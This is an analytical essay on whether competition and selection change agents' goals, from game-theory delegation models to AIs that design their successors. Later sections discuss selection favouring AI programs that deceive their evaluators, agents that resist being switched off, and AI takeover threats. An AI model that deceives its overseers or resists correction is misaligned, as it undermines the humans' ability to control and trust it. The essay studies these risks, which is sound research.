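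Selection could produce the same distortion without any owner planning it. Economists who study the evolution of preferences assume that agents act on their preferences, while selection favors those who do best by some other measure, such as money or offspring. They then ask which preferences survive. In these models, selection takes the place of the owner and that measure takes the place of profit.

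Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that players can benefit from having preferences that differ from their true payoffs. The result covers games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see one another's preferences. In almost every such game, almost any kind of distortion to a player's preferences, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence, makes the player better off if it has the right size and direction. If successful types multiply at the expense of less successful ones, the population never settles on agents whose preferences exactly match their true payoffs.

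The two firms show why. Suppose the first manager acts as if unit cost were only 0.6 lower. If the rival stayed at 10 units, this manager would make 10.3 units and the owner would lose just 0.09, because a small departure from the best choice barely reduces profit. But the rival cuts output to 9.8, and the first owner ends up ahead, with 101.92. The gain from the rival's response to a small distortion is larger than the direct loss.

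The theorem assumes that players settle into an equilibrium where no player's action is at the limit of what is allowed, and that no other equilibrium is very close by. It therefore doesn't cover most games with a short list of possible moves, or games that repeat forever, which usually have too many equilibria for a small change in preferences to have a definite effect.

Heifetz and colleagues also examine an example in which each player sees the other's preferences with some random error of limited size. The players resemble the two firms, and each may overestimate the return on its own output by some amount. In an extension of the example, selection drives this bias towards

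bias = b²α ÷ (4 + 2b − b²)

Here α is the size of the market and b measures how strongly one firm's output affects the other's return. If α is 30 and b approaches 1, the bias approaches 6, the same distortion that the two owners choose deliberately. If b is 0, the firms don't affect each other, so the bias disappears.

This result complicates Hanson's prediction that selection will eventually produce descendants who directly value having descendants. If agents can see one another's goals, selection may leave them permanently wanting something slightly different. The difference won't necessarily be an improvement, because selection may favor either generosity or spite, depending on the game.

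Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied games in which randomly matched pairs of players choose from a finite list of moves, and allowed any preferences to arise. If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could raise its payoff by changing only its own move. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means everyone defects. A rival can't react to preferences it can't see, so selection favors only preferences that lead a player to respond well to what its rival does.

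They found that if preferences are fully visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning it gives players the highest average payoff they could get if everyone played the same way. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the efficient outcome is for everyone to cooperate.

The two owners in the earlier example end up worse off even though they can see each other's managers, because they can choose only how strongly to reward output. Dekel and colleagues also allow preferences that lead an agent to treat its own kind differently. For example, a new type of manager might make 12 units against an ordinary aggressive manager but 7.5 against another of the new type. Its owner still earns 72 against the old type, but when two of the new type meet, they share the monopoly output and each owner earns 112.5, so the new type spreads.

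*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* uses this kind of invasion to challenge earlier models in which preferences for something besides one's own payoff could be stable even if they led to inefficient behaviour. It also notes that more complicated strategies are harder for agents to learn and carry out. If the effort of telling friends from strangers outweighs the benefit, the simpler type may survive.

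How clearly players see each other's preferences can matter more than how often they see them. Dekel and colleagues found that even a tiny chance of seeing them perfectly can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if what players see is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one in which any player who changes their move does worse) stays stable however often they see it.

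### Whether the original agent can take power back

In the delegation models, the manager decides how much to produce, but the owner keeps the profit. Hiring an aggressive manager therefore leaves the book-lover's goals as safe as they were before. The book-lover still owns the firm, still loves books, and can spend the extra money on them. It can also dismiss the manager at the end of the year.

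An agent that rewrites itself or cedes power for good also loses control of the profit. Suppose the successor competes as well as the aggressive manager did but spends only part of its earnings on the original goal. Against a profit-seeking rival, ceding power raises profit from 100 to 112, so the original agent gains only if the successor spends more than 89% of its earnings on that goal. Against an aggressive rival, profit rises from 64 to 72, and the threshold is again about 89%. If the successor spent a fifth of its earnings on something else, the book-lover would get fewer books than if it had kept control.

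For an agent that would otherwise be destroyed, like the beaten system in Omohundro's example, the threshold is zero.

The right to dismiss a delegate protects the owner, but it also makes the delegate less convincing. The rival gives way because the owner can't call the manager off before the goods are sold. Ideally, then, the owner could reverse the appointment only after the contest ended. A one-season contract might do this well enough. But if the contest never ends, such an appointment is permanent.

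A delegate may also refuse to leave. The managers in these models choose only a quantity or a price, so they cannot use the firm's money to resist dismissal. A real delegate chosen for ruthlessness and given most of an agent's power might use that power to stay.

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

1. Others can see its goals and judge from them how it will behave. An agent that partners don't trust may miss good deals, so it might adopt keeping its earlier promises as a final goal and let others verify the change.
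2. Others care directly about what its goals are. It might then change them to please those others, or to frustrate them.
3. It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
4. Part of its utility function takes a lot of storage or processing and is very unlikely to affect a decision. The agent might delete that part to save resources.

The first two depend on other agents. The others could apply to an agent alone in the world, though tight competition might make even small savings in storage attractive.

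In Bostrom's example of the first situation, an agent becomes more trustworthy, whereas the aggressive manager makes a firm more threatening. A book-lover that broke agreements whenever doing so would get it more books would find few trading partners. If it came to value keeping promises for its own sake, it would sometimes give up books to keep one, but the extra trade might still leave it with more books. Bostrom adds that agents that can change their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves.

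A footnote in Bostrom's paper describes a less drastic alternative. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose might adopt a generous goal to gain evidence that the others would be generous too. But Bostrom notes that it could achieve the same thing without changing its goals, by acting at each moment as if it had the generous one. To influence a rival this way, an agent would have to convince the rival that it will keep acting as if it had a different goal.

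### Showing rivals the decision rule

Agents that can read one another's programs have a way to do this. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a game in which each player submits a program to choose its move. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a text that another program can read. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that amounts to:

if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect

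If both players submit this program, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces defection, so gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. Neither player can gain by switching, even though they play only once and neither has come to care about the other or to value cooperation for its own sake.

The two owners could let programs like this choose their managers. Both would appoint profit-seekers and earn 100, and an owner who submitted any other program would earn at most 72. They could do better still by letting the programs set output directly. If each firm makes 7.5 units, together they make the monopoly output and earn 112.5 each. Ordinarily this arrangement would collapse, because an owner whose rival makes 7.5 units can make 11 and earn 126.5. But if each program makes 10 units whenever the other program differs from it, an owner who submits something else can earn no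 more than 100. So each owner earns slightly more than the 112 available from sending an aggressive manager against a gentle rival, and both can do so at once. (Their customers pay for this through higher prices.)

Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in games with any number of players and a finite list of moves. The players must be able to reach the outcome through their own choices, which may be random, and each must get at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can be sure of getting if all the others try to minimize its payoff. The proof assumes that every program can read the others and eventually stops and chooses a move, and that the program a player submits is the one that runs.

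Many of these outcomes are unfair. Either firm can make the product worthless to its rival by producing 30 units, so each owner's threat point is 0. Programs could therefore sustain a split in which one firm makes 14 units and earns 210 while the other makes 1 unit and earns 15. If one owner could commit first to a program that enforced this split, the other would be in much the same position as the seller of Schelling's house. With readable programs, an agent may not have to change its goals, but it can still lose most of the resources it needs to achieve them.

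Checking for identical text is also fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that someone in another community might write a slightly different version of the same program, and the two versions would defect against each other. Some researchers have instead designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers another solution. Its program usually simulates how the other program would act against it, then does the same. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. If that chance is 1 in 100, the chain of simulations lasts about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start.

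An owner who always appointed an aggressive manager would average 72.4 against this program, compared with 100 for cooperating. In 1% of cases, the program would appoint a profit-seeker without looking, and the owner would get 112. In the other 99%, it would respond with an aggressive manager, and the owner would get 72.

Simulation tolerates differences in wording, but with three players, each simulated program usually has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every step. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* also notes that even with two players, Oesterheld's approach cannot enforce every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

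Even if programs can commit agents to actions, a delegate with a goal has an advantage over a fixed promise, because it can adapt to events the owner didn't foresee. The first owner could earn the same 112 without an aggressive manager by publicly committing to make 14 units, since the rival would still respond with 8. But suppose demand then falls, so that the margin is 18 minus total output. The owner who has to make 14 units would earn only 28. An aggressive manager would cut production to 10 units and earn 40, while a profit-seeker would earn 36.

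A program can adapt too, by making the same calculation as the aggressive manager. The owner could run this program for a season and then go back to ordinary business without ever changing its own goals. Whether an agent follows such a rule or has the goal itself matters less as the rule covers more of what the agent does and lasts longer. A book-lover that must act ruthlessly in everything, forever, is in the same position as Bostrom's eudaimonic agents that have to suppress their inclinations permanently.

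Agents would still have a reason to change their goals if rivals could judge their goals more easily than their decision rules. This is often true of people. Nobody can read a general's plans for every crisis, but an enemy can learn from the general's career how willing he is to fight. Software might be easier to inspect, but reading a program's code is not always enough to predict what it will do, and a rival would also need proof that the agent was running the code it had shown. Agents that could provide such proof might go further and agree to build a shared successor. For other agents, appointing someone with a reputation for ruthlessness might still be the only way to make a threat that rivals believed.

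## Copying a ruthless rival's strategy while keeping one's goals

A book-lover who hires a ruthless manager wants only his methods. A book-lover who could use those methods equally well would not need to appoint him or become like him. This argument fails when rivals respond directly to an agent's goals, as the two owners' rivals did. Even when rivals respond only to what an agent does, some goals may make competing harder than others do.

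### The strategy-stealing assumption

The term "strategy stealing" comes from a mathematical proof about games like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player, and win. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

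Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to the long-term future. Suppose an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People split into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and every group copies what the AI does. All hundred players have the same resources and methods, so each should expect 1% of the eventual influence, which leaves people with an expected 99%. Christiano credits this argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

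The argument for copying a rival AI's strategy assumes that for anything the AI could do to influence the long run, a group of people of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for, which people need because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Copying is easiest with money, because an AI working for people can make the same investments as its rival and pay the profits to those people instead. But a minority can't always copy a majority. For example, dealing mainly with those who share your goals works better the more of them there are.

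If the assumption holds, competition changes what agents do but not their goals. The book-lover and a rival that loves only growth save, fight and bargain in the same way, and differ only in how they use what they win. Neither grows faster, so selection can't favour one goal over the other. Shulman's settlers, who race first and enjoy themselves later, rely on this. But the assumption protects only an agent's share of what remains. If the hundred players destroy half the world in the contest, people keep 99% of the other half.

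Christiano thinks the assumption is plausible enough to be a default, but he admits he has no clean argument for it and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers AI alignment the most important of these. If every sufficiently clever AI wanted to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who wanted paperclips.

A minority with 1% of the world's resources might also threaten to destroy everything unless it got half, and the majority couldn't usefully copy that threat. AIs with simple, explicit goals might agree on a joint plan while people were still arguing about how to carry out theirs. One reader of the post pointed out that an AI nobody knew about could kill everyone before they realised there was a strategy to copy.

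People also want things besides future influence. If the AI invests all of its 1 unit of resources and people invest only a tenth of their 99, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which is right if people reinvest everything their tenth earns. If they spend part of the earnings every year, their share keeps shrinking.

Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that defers to its owner will repeat the owner's mistakes. Christiano answered that the owner doesn't need to understand the strategy. She can tell her AI to acquire whatever will help her get what she wants and to make sure she stays in control. This seems a good answer, but it makes alignment even more important, because her AI has to be as clever as its rivals and also trustworthy when she can't follow its reasoning.

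### Leaving the competition to machines

People's goals can change as they compete. Someone who spends 30 years fighting for market share to pay for something else she wants may no longer want it by the end.

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano suggests a way to keep competition from interfering with deliberation, his word for working out what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Two people, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they had finished deliberating, but they would have to halt all fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Instead, each could hand the competition to an AI that makes money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Alice's own work would soon matter so little that she could spend all her time thinking. Once she knew what she wanted, her AI would use its winnings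 to pursue it.

Christiano sees several weaknesses in this plan. Alice and Bob want to talk because they can learn from each other, but each could use the conversation to manipulate the other. They would also benefit from promising each other fair treatment before either knows who will end up with more power. If they talk at a comfortable pace while their AIs compete at full speed, one of them may win before they reach an agreement, and the winner will have less reason to be generous.

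Competition might also keep deliberation sane. Christiano describes a community that reasons badly and reaches mad conclusions about what to do with its resources. Normally it would lose ground to people with more accurate beliefs, but if its AI protects its wealth, nothing stops it from spending a large part of the universe on a mistake. Dai goes further and suggests that few people may know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. Dai argues that Europe's Enlightenment standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or match European living standards. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift the way clothing fashions do.

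Dai expects bad deliberation to lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that 10% will be lost to mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thinks competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second, so by his estimate it would save about 5% of the future's potential value. Dai cites a recent decline in the quality of public argument, while Christiano sees little evidence that such declines become permanent. Neither has evidence that would settle the disagreement, since no society has ever been both safe from competition and free to think for centuries.

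### Wasteful competition and true disadvantages

In a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Today one person often fills all three roles, as when a worker earns money for her own comfort. Carlsmith expects human labour to eventually become uncompetitive at almost everything. But human values could still do well if capable AIs worked for them, just as parents who are bad at fighting burglars can protect their children by hiring a guard.

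He then asks whether those values would be a handicap even if building AIs to serve them were easy. He thinks people often confuse two problems here, and he cites Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* as an example of the confusion. One problem is negative-sum competition, such as an arms race between states that would both prefer small arsenals. The other is a disadvantage in which an agent loses ground because of what it values, even if nobody wastes anything. In that case the rival is doing well, so it has no reason to agree to stop.

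Carlsmith lists several features of good values that might put them at a real disadvantage. Some mainly leave an agent with fewer resources, while others could change its goals or those of its successors.

### Disadvantages that cost resources

An agent that only wants paperclips will lie and steal whenever that yields more of them, so a rival with moral constraints will lose some contests it could have won. If the rival thinks lying is wrong whatever the benefit, it has no reason to drop the rule and just ends up with less. An agent that avoids lying only because lies usually backfire can lie when the stakes are high enough, without changing its final goals. People often hold a rule sincerely but not absolutely, and years of pressure might wear it away, which would change their goals. Constraints can also help an agent compete. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that finds more trading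 partners because it values keeping promises.

The winning methods may do harm. Suppose the most productive workforce is one that works in terror. An agent that doesn't care about suffering will use it. A eudaimonic agent could use it too, but would have to count the suffering against whatever it won. If it values a galaxy at 100 and the suffering counts as a loss of 30, winning still leaves it 70 ahead, but if the loss is 120, it does better to lose the galaxy. In either case the agent keeps its goals but achieves less than a rival that doesn't care about suffering. Carlsmith considers a century or so of evidence rather thin for judging every possible political system, though the success of liberal democracies may suggest that decent methods win anyway.

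Agents with dependants have more to protect. Christiano imagines an AI that threatens people with an engineered plague, which would be no threat to a rival that cared only about paperclips. He thinks people could survive by going into cold storage until the danger passed, but that most would hate it. Machines have weaknesses too, since they rely on complicated infrastructure. Caring about dependants takes resources, but that gives an agent little reason to stop caring. A mother who stopped loving her children could no longer be blackmailed through them, but she wouldn't want to stop loving them.

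Reflection takes time, and less thoughtful rivals can use that time to expand. How much is lost depends greatly on whether everyone waits. Christiano estimates that if the world delayed settling space by a year, it would lose about a billionth of the future's value. But in the race between neighbouring civilisations, a side that waited alone could lose everything within ten years. Waiting doesn't itself change an agent's goals, but competition can help determine them by pressuring the agent to settle for its first answer while it is still working out what it wants.

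### Disadvantages that change goals

Some goals may be easier to persuade people of than others. Christiano, who credits Dai with the point, suggests that a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win more converts than a subtle one. If so, people with subtler values can't match its followers by arguing equally hard. An AI that takes orders from a human has a related weakness, because an enemy who can change the human's mind doesn't need to defeat the AI. Persuasion can therefore change the goals themselves, though people are often glad that an argument changed their minds. Christiano worries more about arguments that somebody found by searching for whatever would persuade people.

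Preventing value drift also takes resources, which agents that don't mind what their successors want can use for other things. Suppose an agent can use 1% of its resources each generation to make sure its successor shares its goals. If it doesn't, 5% of the resources still serving its goals shift to other goals each generation. Suppose also that all these goals are equally good for growth and that two lineages start with equal resources.

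| After 100 generations | Careful lineage | Careless lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the two lineages' combined resources | 27% | 73% |
| Part of its own resources still serving the original goal | 100% | 0.6% |

The careful agent has about 62 times as much working for its original goal as the careless one. Anyone who cares about a particular goal should therefore run the checks. But the careless lineage is nearly three times as large, so selection favours carelessness even though it ruins the goals of almost every careless agent. Only an agent that is happy for any successor to have power loses nothing by being careless.

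One contributor to a forum debate used this kind of argument to put the chance that competition will shape values indefinitely at more than 30%. They noted that today's most powerful societies are not the ones that try hardest to make everybody think alike. A critic called the comparison contrived, because people have innate tastes that no government chose.

The critic also expected checking to eventually take a trivial share of an AI's resources. An AI able to take stars apart could easily check a successor ten times over, and would have every reason to, because a hostile successor would be a disaster. After a few generations it would know how to preserve its goals, and later upgrades would take almost no effort. The contributor replied that the problem gets harder as the minds involved become more capable. A superintelligence could probably work out how to align a human-sized mind in five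 minutes, but perhaps not another superintelligence. An AI that had learned its goal might not know which parts of its own network produced that goal.

If checks took a millionth of an agent's resources instead of a hundredth, the careless lineage would need about 690,000 generations to become twice as large as the careful one. Carelessness is therefore most dangerous early on, when checking takes a large share of resources and the first agent to use a new design could gain a lot from it.

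Carlsmith's most worrying case is valuing growth for its own sake. Competing with locusts uses up an agent's resources, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to adopt locust values. A book-lover would see becoming a locust as about as bad as becoming an arsonist. Carlsmith also admits the comparison is slightly unfair, because he can pick whichever rival makes good values look weakest. Competitiveness also may not be a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land.

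### How means could become ends

A population can move towards locust values without anyone choosing them. Carlsmith suggests that agents which come to value useful things like power for their own sake may gain a small advantage, and that selection could then favour each further step. For example, the book-lover might save money to buy books. A version of it that also enjoys saving would be less tempted to stop, and its successor might enjoy saving a little more. After many such steps, its successors could have a vast fortune but little interest in reading.

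Everyday experience gives reason to doubt that useful habits turn into final goals so easily. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *When does competition lead to recognisable values* recalls learning as a child to ask their parents for lifts, then dropping the habit soon after it stopped being useful. They also used one kind of appointment calendar for years and switched when somebody suggested a better one. People rely on huge numbers of such habits and change them all the time. An agent that saves money only to buy books should likewise be able to stop saving.

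Reasoning alone shouldn't turn means into ends, but evolution has often done so. Our ancestors needed food to survive and have children, and we enjoy eating whether or not it serves either purpose. Learning from rewards might have a similar effect, and so might a change of generations, if children learned to save without learning what the savings were for. The gradual change of means into ends is therefore most dangerous to agents that learn their goals or often replace themselves. An agent has a better chance of noticing this change if it keeps an explicit record of its goals and checks its successors against that record. For other agents, the clearest sign may be that they keep accumulating resources after the competitive pressure stops.

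### Values that competition produced

Evolution also gave people friendship, which they value for its own sake and which helped their ancestors survive. Millidge (2026) bases a much more hopeful view on this in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a keynote from December 2025. Millidge argues that if harsh competition destroyed everything except the drive to reproduce, it could never have produced creatures like us.

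The talk first questions whether competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so being better at one thing usually means being worse at another. A successful species also creates opportunities for others to exploit it. Biologists call the result frequency-dependent selection, which means that a type's advantage changes with how common it is. For example, if ruthless agents have a 10% advantage when they are rare but lose 0.2 percentage points of it for every 1% of the world they hold, their share stops growing at 50%, where the advantage reaches zero.

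Millidge then argues that competition favours cooperation, because a group that works together can beat individuals who don't. Affection helps animals form such groups, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy discourages anyone from becoming too powerful. Large societies also support cooperation by teaching each generation kindness, honour and liberalism.

Some of this follows from simple game theory. Suppose the two AI companies in the earlier prisoner's dilemma may meet more than once, and one of them starts by cooperating, then copies whatever the other did last. If the other company always defects, it gains 1 in the first round (scoring 4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (scoring 1 instead of 3). Cooperating is therefore the better choice if the chance of another round is always more than one in three.

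Millidge adds that agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, good communication, and a memory of how others behaved. Cheating has to be possible, or there would be no need for values that prevent it. It also has to be too hard for agents to calculate the best move every time, so that they rely on rules like "don't steal". AIs might remember and communicate better than people do, which would help. But they might also differ hugely in power, or be clever enough to work out exactly when to defect. Millidge accepts that they might then cooperate without having values in the moral philosopher's sense.

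Critics thought this last possibility was very likely. The commenter with the appointment calendar argued that someone who stays loyal only while it is useful is not a friend, and that any competent AI could calculate when to cooperate without caring about anyone. Another reader said that evolution could have given intelligent social animals instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. A third compared a society of cooperating machines to a world of only corporations, which can keep promises and build reputations without containing anything worth caring about. Another pointed out that competition produced kindness mainly between humans of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

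Millidge conceded much of this in reply. The revised claim is that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but doesn't always, and that the resulting cooperation needn't include humans. This seems hard to deny, and it refutes the idea that fierce competition must destroy everything we value. But the human case is weaker evidence than it looks. We judge our drives with minds that the same competition shaped, so it isn't surprising that we approve of many of them, just as a species that had evolved to eat its weaker siblings might approve of doing so.

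Even if Millidge's original view were right, it wouldn't give any particular agent much security. Competition might fill the world with affectionate, playful and trustworthy agents, none of whom cared about books. Millidge suggests that people make as many AIs as possible share at least some human values, so that a large majority would have reason to unite against a paperclip-maker. Those AIs would then have to keep the shared values as they designed their own replacements.

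## AI systems that design their successors

AIs already do a substantial part of the work of designing later AIs, and they can pass on human values only if those values survive each redesign. Companies will keep running the successors that do best at what the companies reward, which may not be the ones that kept the original goal.

### Breeding or wild evolution

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that competition between developers will favour selfish AIs. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options. It may seldom break the law, but it tends to earn more, so other companies copy it. Managers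 who have gone months without having to correct an agent stop checking its work. Agents that a company can't easily switch off also stay in use longer, even if nobody designed them to resist. Once AIs design other AIs, Hendrycks expects the systems that their original programmers constrained least to improve fastest and drift furthest.

Boudry and Friederich reply that AI companies are like breeders, who can select for docility. They expect blind selection, where nobody chooses the survivors, to produce selfishness, but AI companies decide which systems to develop, release and retire. Competition between companies needn't prevent them from selecting for docility. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has still become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that bred AIs must be safe, since an army could breed them to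 kill.

Both sides agree that blind selection would be dangerous. They disagree about whether people will keep control over which AIs get copied and use it to favour the traits they want. Hendrycks expects competition to remove that choice, because a company that insists on a scrupulous agent may lose business to one that doesn't.

### Directed design

A mathematical model from April 2026 gives people full control over which AIs get copied, and things can still go wrong. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris of University College London adapts biology's selection-mutation model, which tracks the amount of each type from one generation to the next:

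y(t + 1) = Q F y(t)

Here y(t) lists how much of each type exists in generation t. F multiplies each amount by that type's fitness, and Q sorts the offspring into types. Written out for a single type n, the equation is

amount of n next time = sum over all types m of (chance that m produces n) × (fitness of m) × (amount of m now)

In Harris's version, a type is a program, and its fitness is how much computing power people allocate to its descendants. Q contains the probability that each program designs each possible successor. People control F but not Q, because a program's code determines what it designs.

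DNA mutations are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can undo an earlier one. A biological population can therefore settle into a steady mix of types. An AI, however, may design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, and the changes are not random. Harris represents this as an infinite tree of programs, whose branches lead from each program to the successors it might design and never back. Without further assumptions, average fitness need not rise, and it could fall to zero if every program designed a slightly less fit one.

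A program's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation. The average is geometric, so a line that doubles and then grows eightfold has an average factor of four. A line whose exponent stays above that of all the others combined eventually takes over.

### Three lines of book-lovers

Harris avoids attributing intentions to programs, but his model can track any trait that a program either has or lacks, which could include loving books. Suppose three book-loving programs each start with 100 units of computing.

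- The copier has a fitness of 2 and designs only exact copies of itself.
- The sprinter has a fitness of 4 but designs badly. All its descendants love books, but their fitness is only 1.
- The redesigner has a fitness of 1. Nine-tenths of its successors are just like it, and the rest are a new design with a fitness of 3, which copies itself exactly and doesn't care about books.

| Generation | Copier's line | Sprinter's line | Redesigner's line | Computing still devoted to books |
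|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 29% | 57% | 14% | 99% |
| 5 | 66% | 8% | 25% | 76% |
| 10 | 27% | 0.1% | 73% | 27% |
| 20 | 0.6% | almost 0% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The lineage exponents are 2 for the copier, 1 for the sprinter and 3 for the redesigner. The redesigner starts with the lowest fitness, but its lineage ends up with nearly everything.

At first, love of books declines because the redesigner hands power to successors that don't share it. Later, it declines because those successors grow faster than everyone else. Between generations 5 and 6, the share of computing that doesn't go to books rises from 24% to 34%, and new redesigns account for less than 0.1 percentage points of that increase. The copier's goals never change, but it still loses almost all of its share.

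Boudry and Friederich expect highly intelligent AIs to plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. A redesigner that planned well and judged the future by its present goal would never have built the new design. But planning within one lineage doesn't stop selection between lineages, and one careless redesigner is enough to create the copier's problem.

### When fitness reaches its maximum

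Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level that reachable programs attain or come arbitrarily close to, if two conditions hold. Fitness must have a ceiling, and there must be a minimum chance, η, that applies to every program, of producing a locked copy of itself. This minimum can be tiny. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and makes only more locked copies. Locked copies preserve each good design, so a run of bad successors can't eliminate it. In the long run, nearly all programs are locked copies with close to the maximum fitness.

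Locking reverses the result of the example. If every program locks one successor in 100, the sprinter's locked copies all keep its fitness of 4 and its love of books. They hold about 73% of all computing by generation 10 and over 98% by generation 20. This supports Shulman's view that accurate copying can preserve a goal through intense competition. But locking preserves whatever goal the fittest program has. If the new design had a fitness of 5, programs that didn't care about books would take over, and exact copying would keep their goals from changing.

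If fitness has no upper limit, locking may not be enough. A single very fit new design could outgrow all earlier locked copies, and most of its own successors could be worthless. With η at 1%, nearly 99% of programs could be worthless in any given generation even as average fitness rose without limit.

### Success without usefulness

People care about what programs do for them, which Harris calls utility and treats separately from fitness. Suppose the expected utility of a program changes smoothly with its fitness and stays within fixed limits. Then, if the two conditions for maximum fitness hold, average utility approaches the expected utility at maximum fitness. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this value is high. It could be low if, for example, the fittest programs are addictive instead of helpful.

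If harm has no upper limit, utility can collapse even as fitness converges. Suppose the share of dangerous programs halves every generation while the harm each one does triples. After ten generations, the dangerous share is about a thousandth of what it was, but total harm is about 58 times its original level.

In Harris's extreme case, a single program with zero fitness causes an infinitely bad catastrophe, so even a small chance of such a program outweighs everything the others achieve. Real losses are presumably finite, but a loss as large as human extinction could outweigh those achievements in much the same way.

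Deception can spread even if people choose every survivor. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of what they gain from real capability and what they gain from misleading their evaluators. If capability can add at most 10 and deception at most 4, the maximum fitness is 14. Harris proves that, under the same two conditions, average fitness approaches this maximum, which requires nearly all programs to be close to the maximum in both capability and deception.

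Even a small reward for deception matters. If deception makes one line of AI systems 10% fitter than an equally capable honest line, the deceptive line's share of all computing can grow from 1% to 99% in under 100 generations.

The proof assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so deceptive programs are no worse at designing capable successors. If deception made programs less capable, selection might not maximise both. Harris's model also leaves out communication, alliances and any response by programs to what people or other programs do.

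Boudry and Friederich objected that an AI which hides selfish motives from its breeders must already have them, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. Harris's result doesn't depend on motives. A program that merely sounds more certain than it should would spread in the same way if evaluators rewarded overconfidence. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that deception is a disadvantage because AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. But selection could still favour deception that the companies miss.

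The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. But a breeder who misjudges a dog soon finds out, and one dog can do only limited harm. An AI that designs its successors could pass on a hidden fault many times before anyone noticed.

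The three also argue that people breed animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect who is in control, whereas they will breed AIs for intelligence. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill alone needn't bring a desire for power. But a chess program has no influence over its replacement, so the example is less reassuring about systems whose job is to design other systems.

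Harris suggests that people could reduce selection for deception by allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people.

### Experiments with populations of agents

Few experiments have put populations of language-model agents under selection, and they mostly measure performance or cooperation rather than whether a goal survives. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) comes closest to Harris's question. In it, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model is given before its task.

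Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes were free, but each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors to create a replacement. Neither the agents nor Claude knew the payment rules or received any feedback. In a third condition, without money, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times.

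| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

An average agent initially lost a little over 200 units a round in either market. To break even, it had to get 80% of answers right in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second. Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The model does sums better when it writes out the steps, so the prompts that saved tokens also produced more mistakes.

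The changes under random replacement were not statistically significant, but they may mean that Claude tends to write more elaborate prompts even without selection. If so, some of the improvement in the first market could come from directed redesign, the part of Harris's equation that people don't control.

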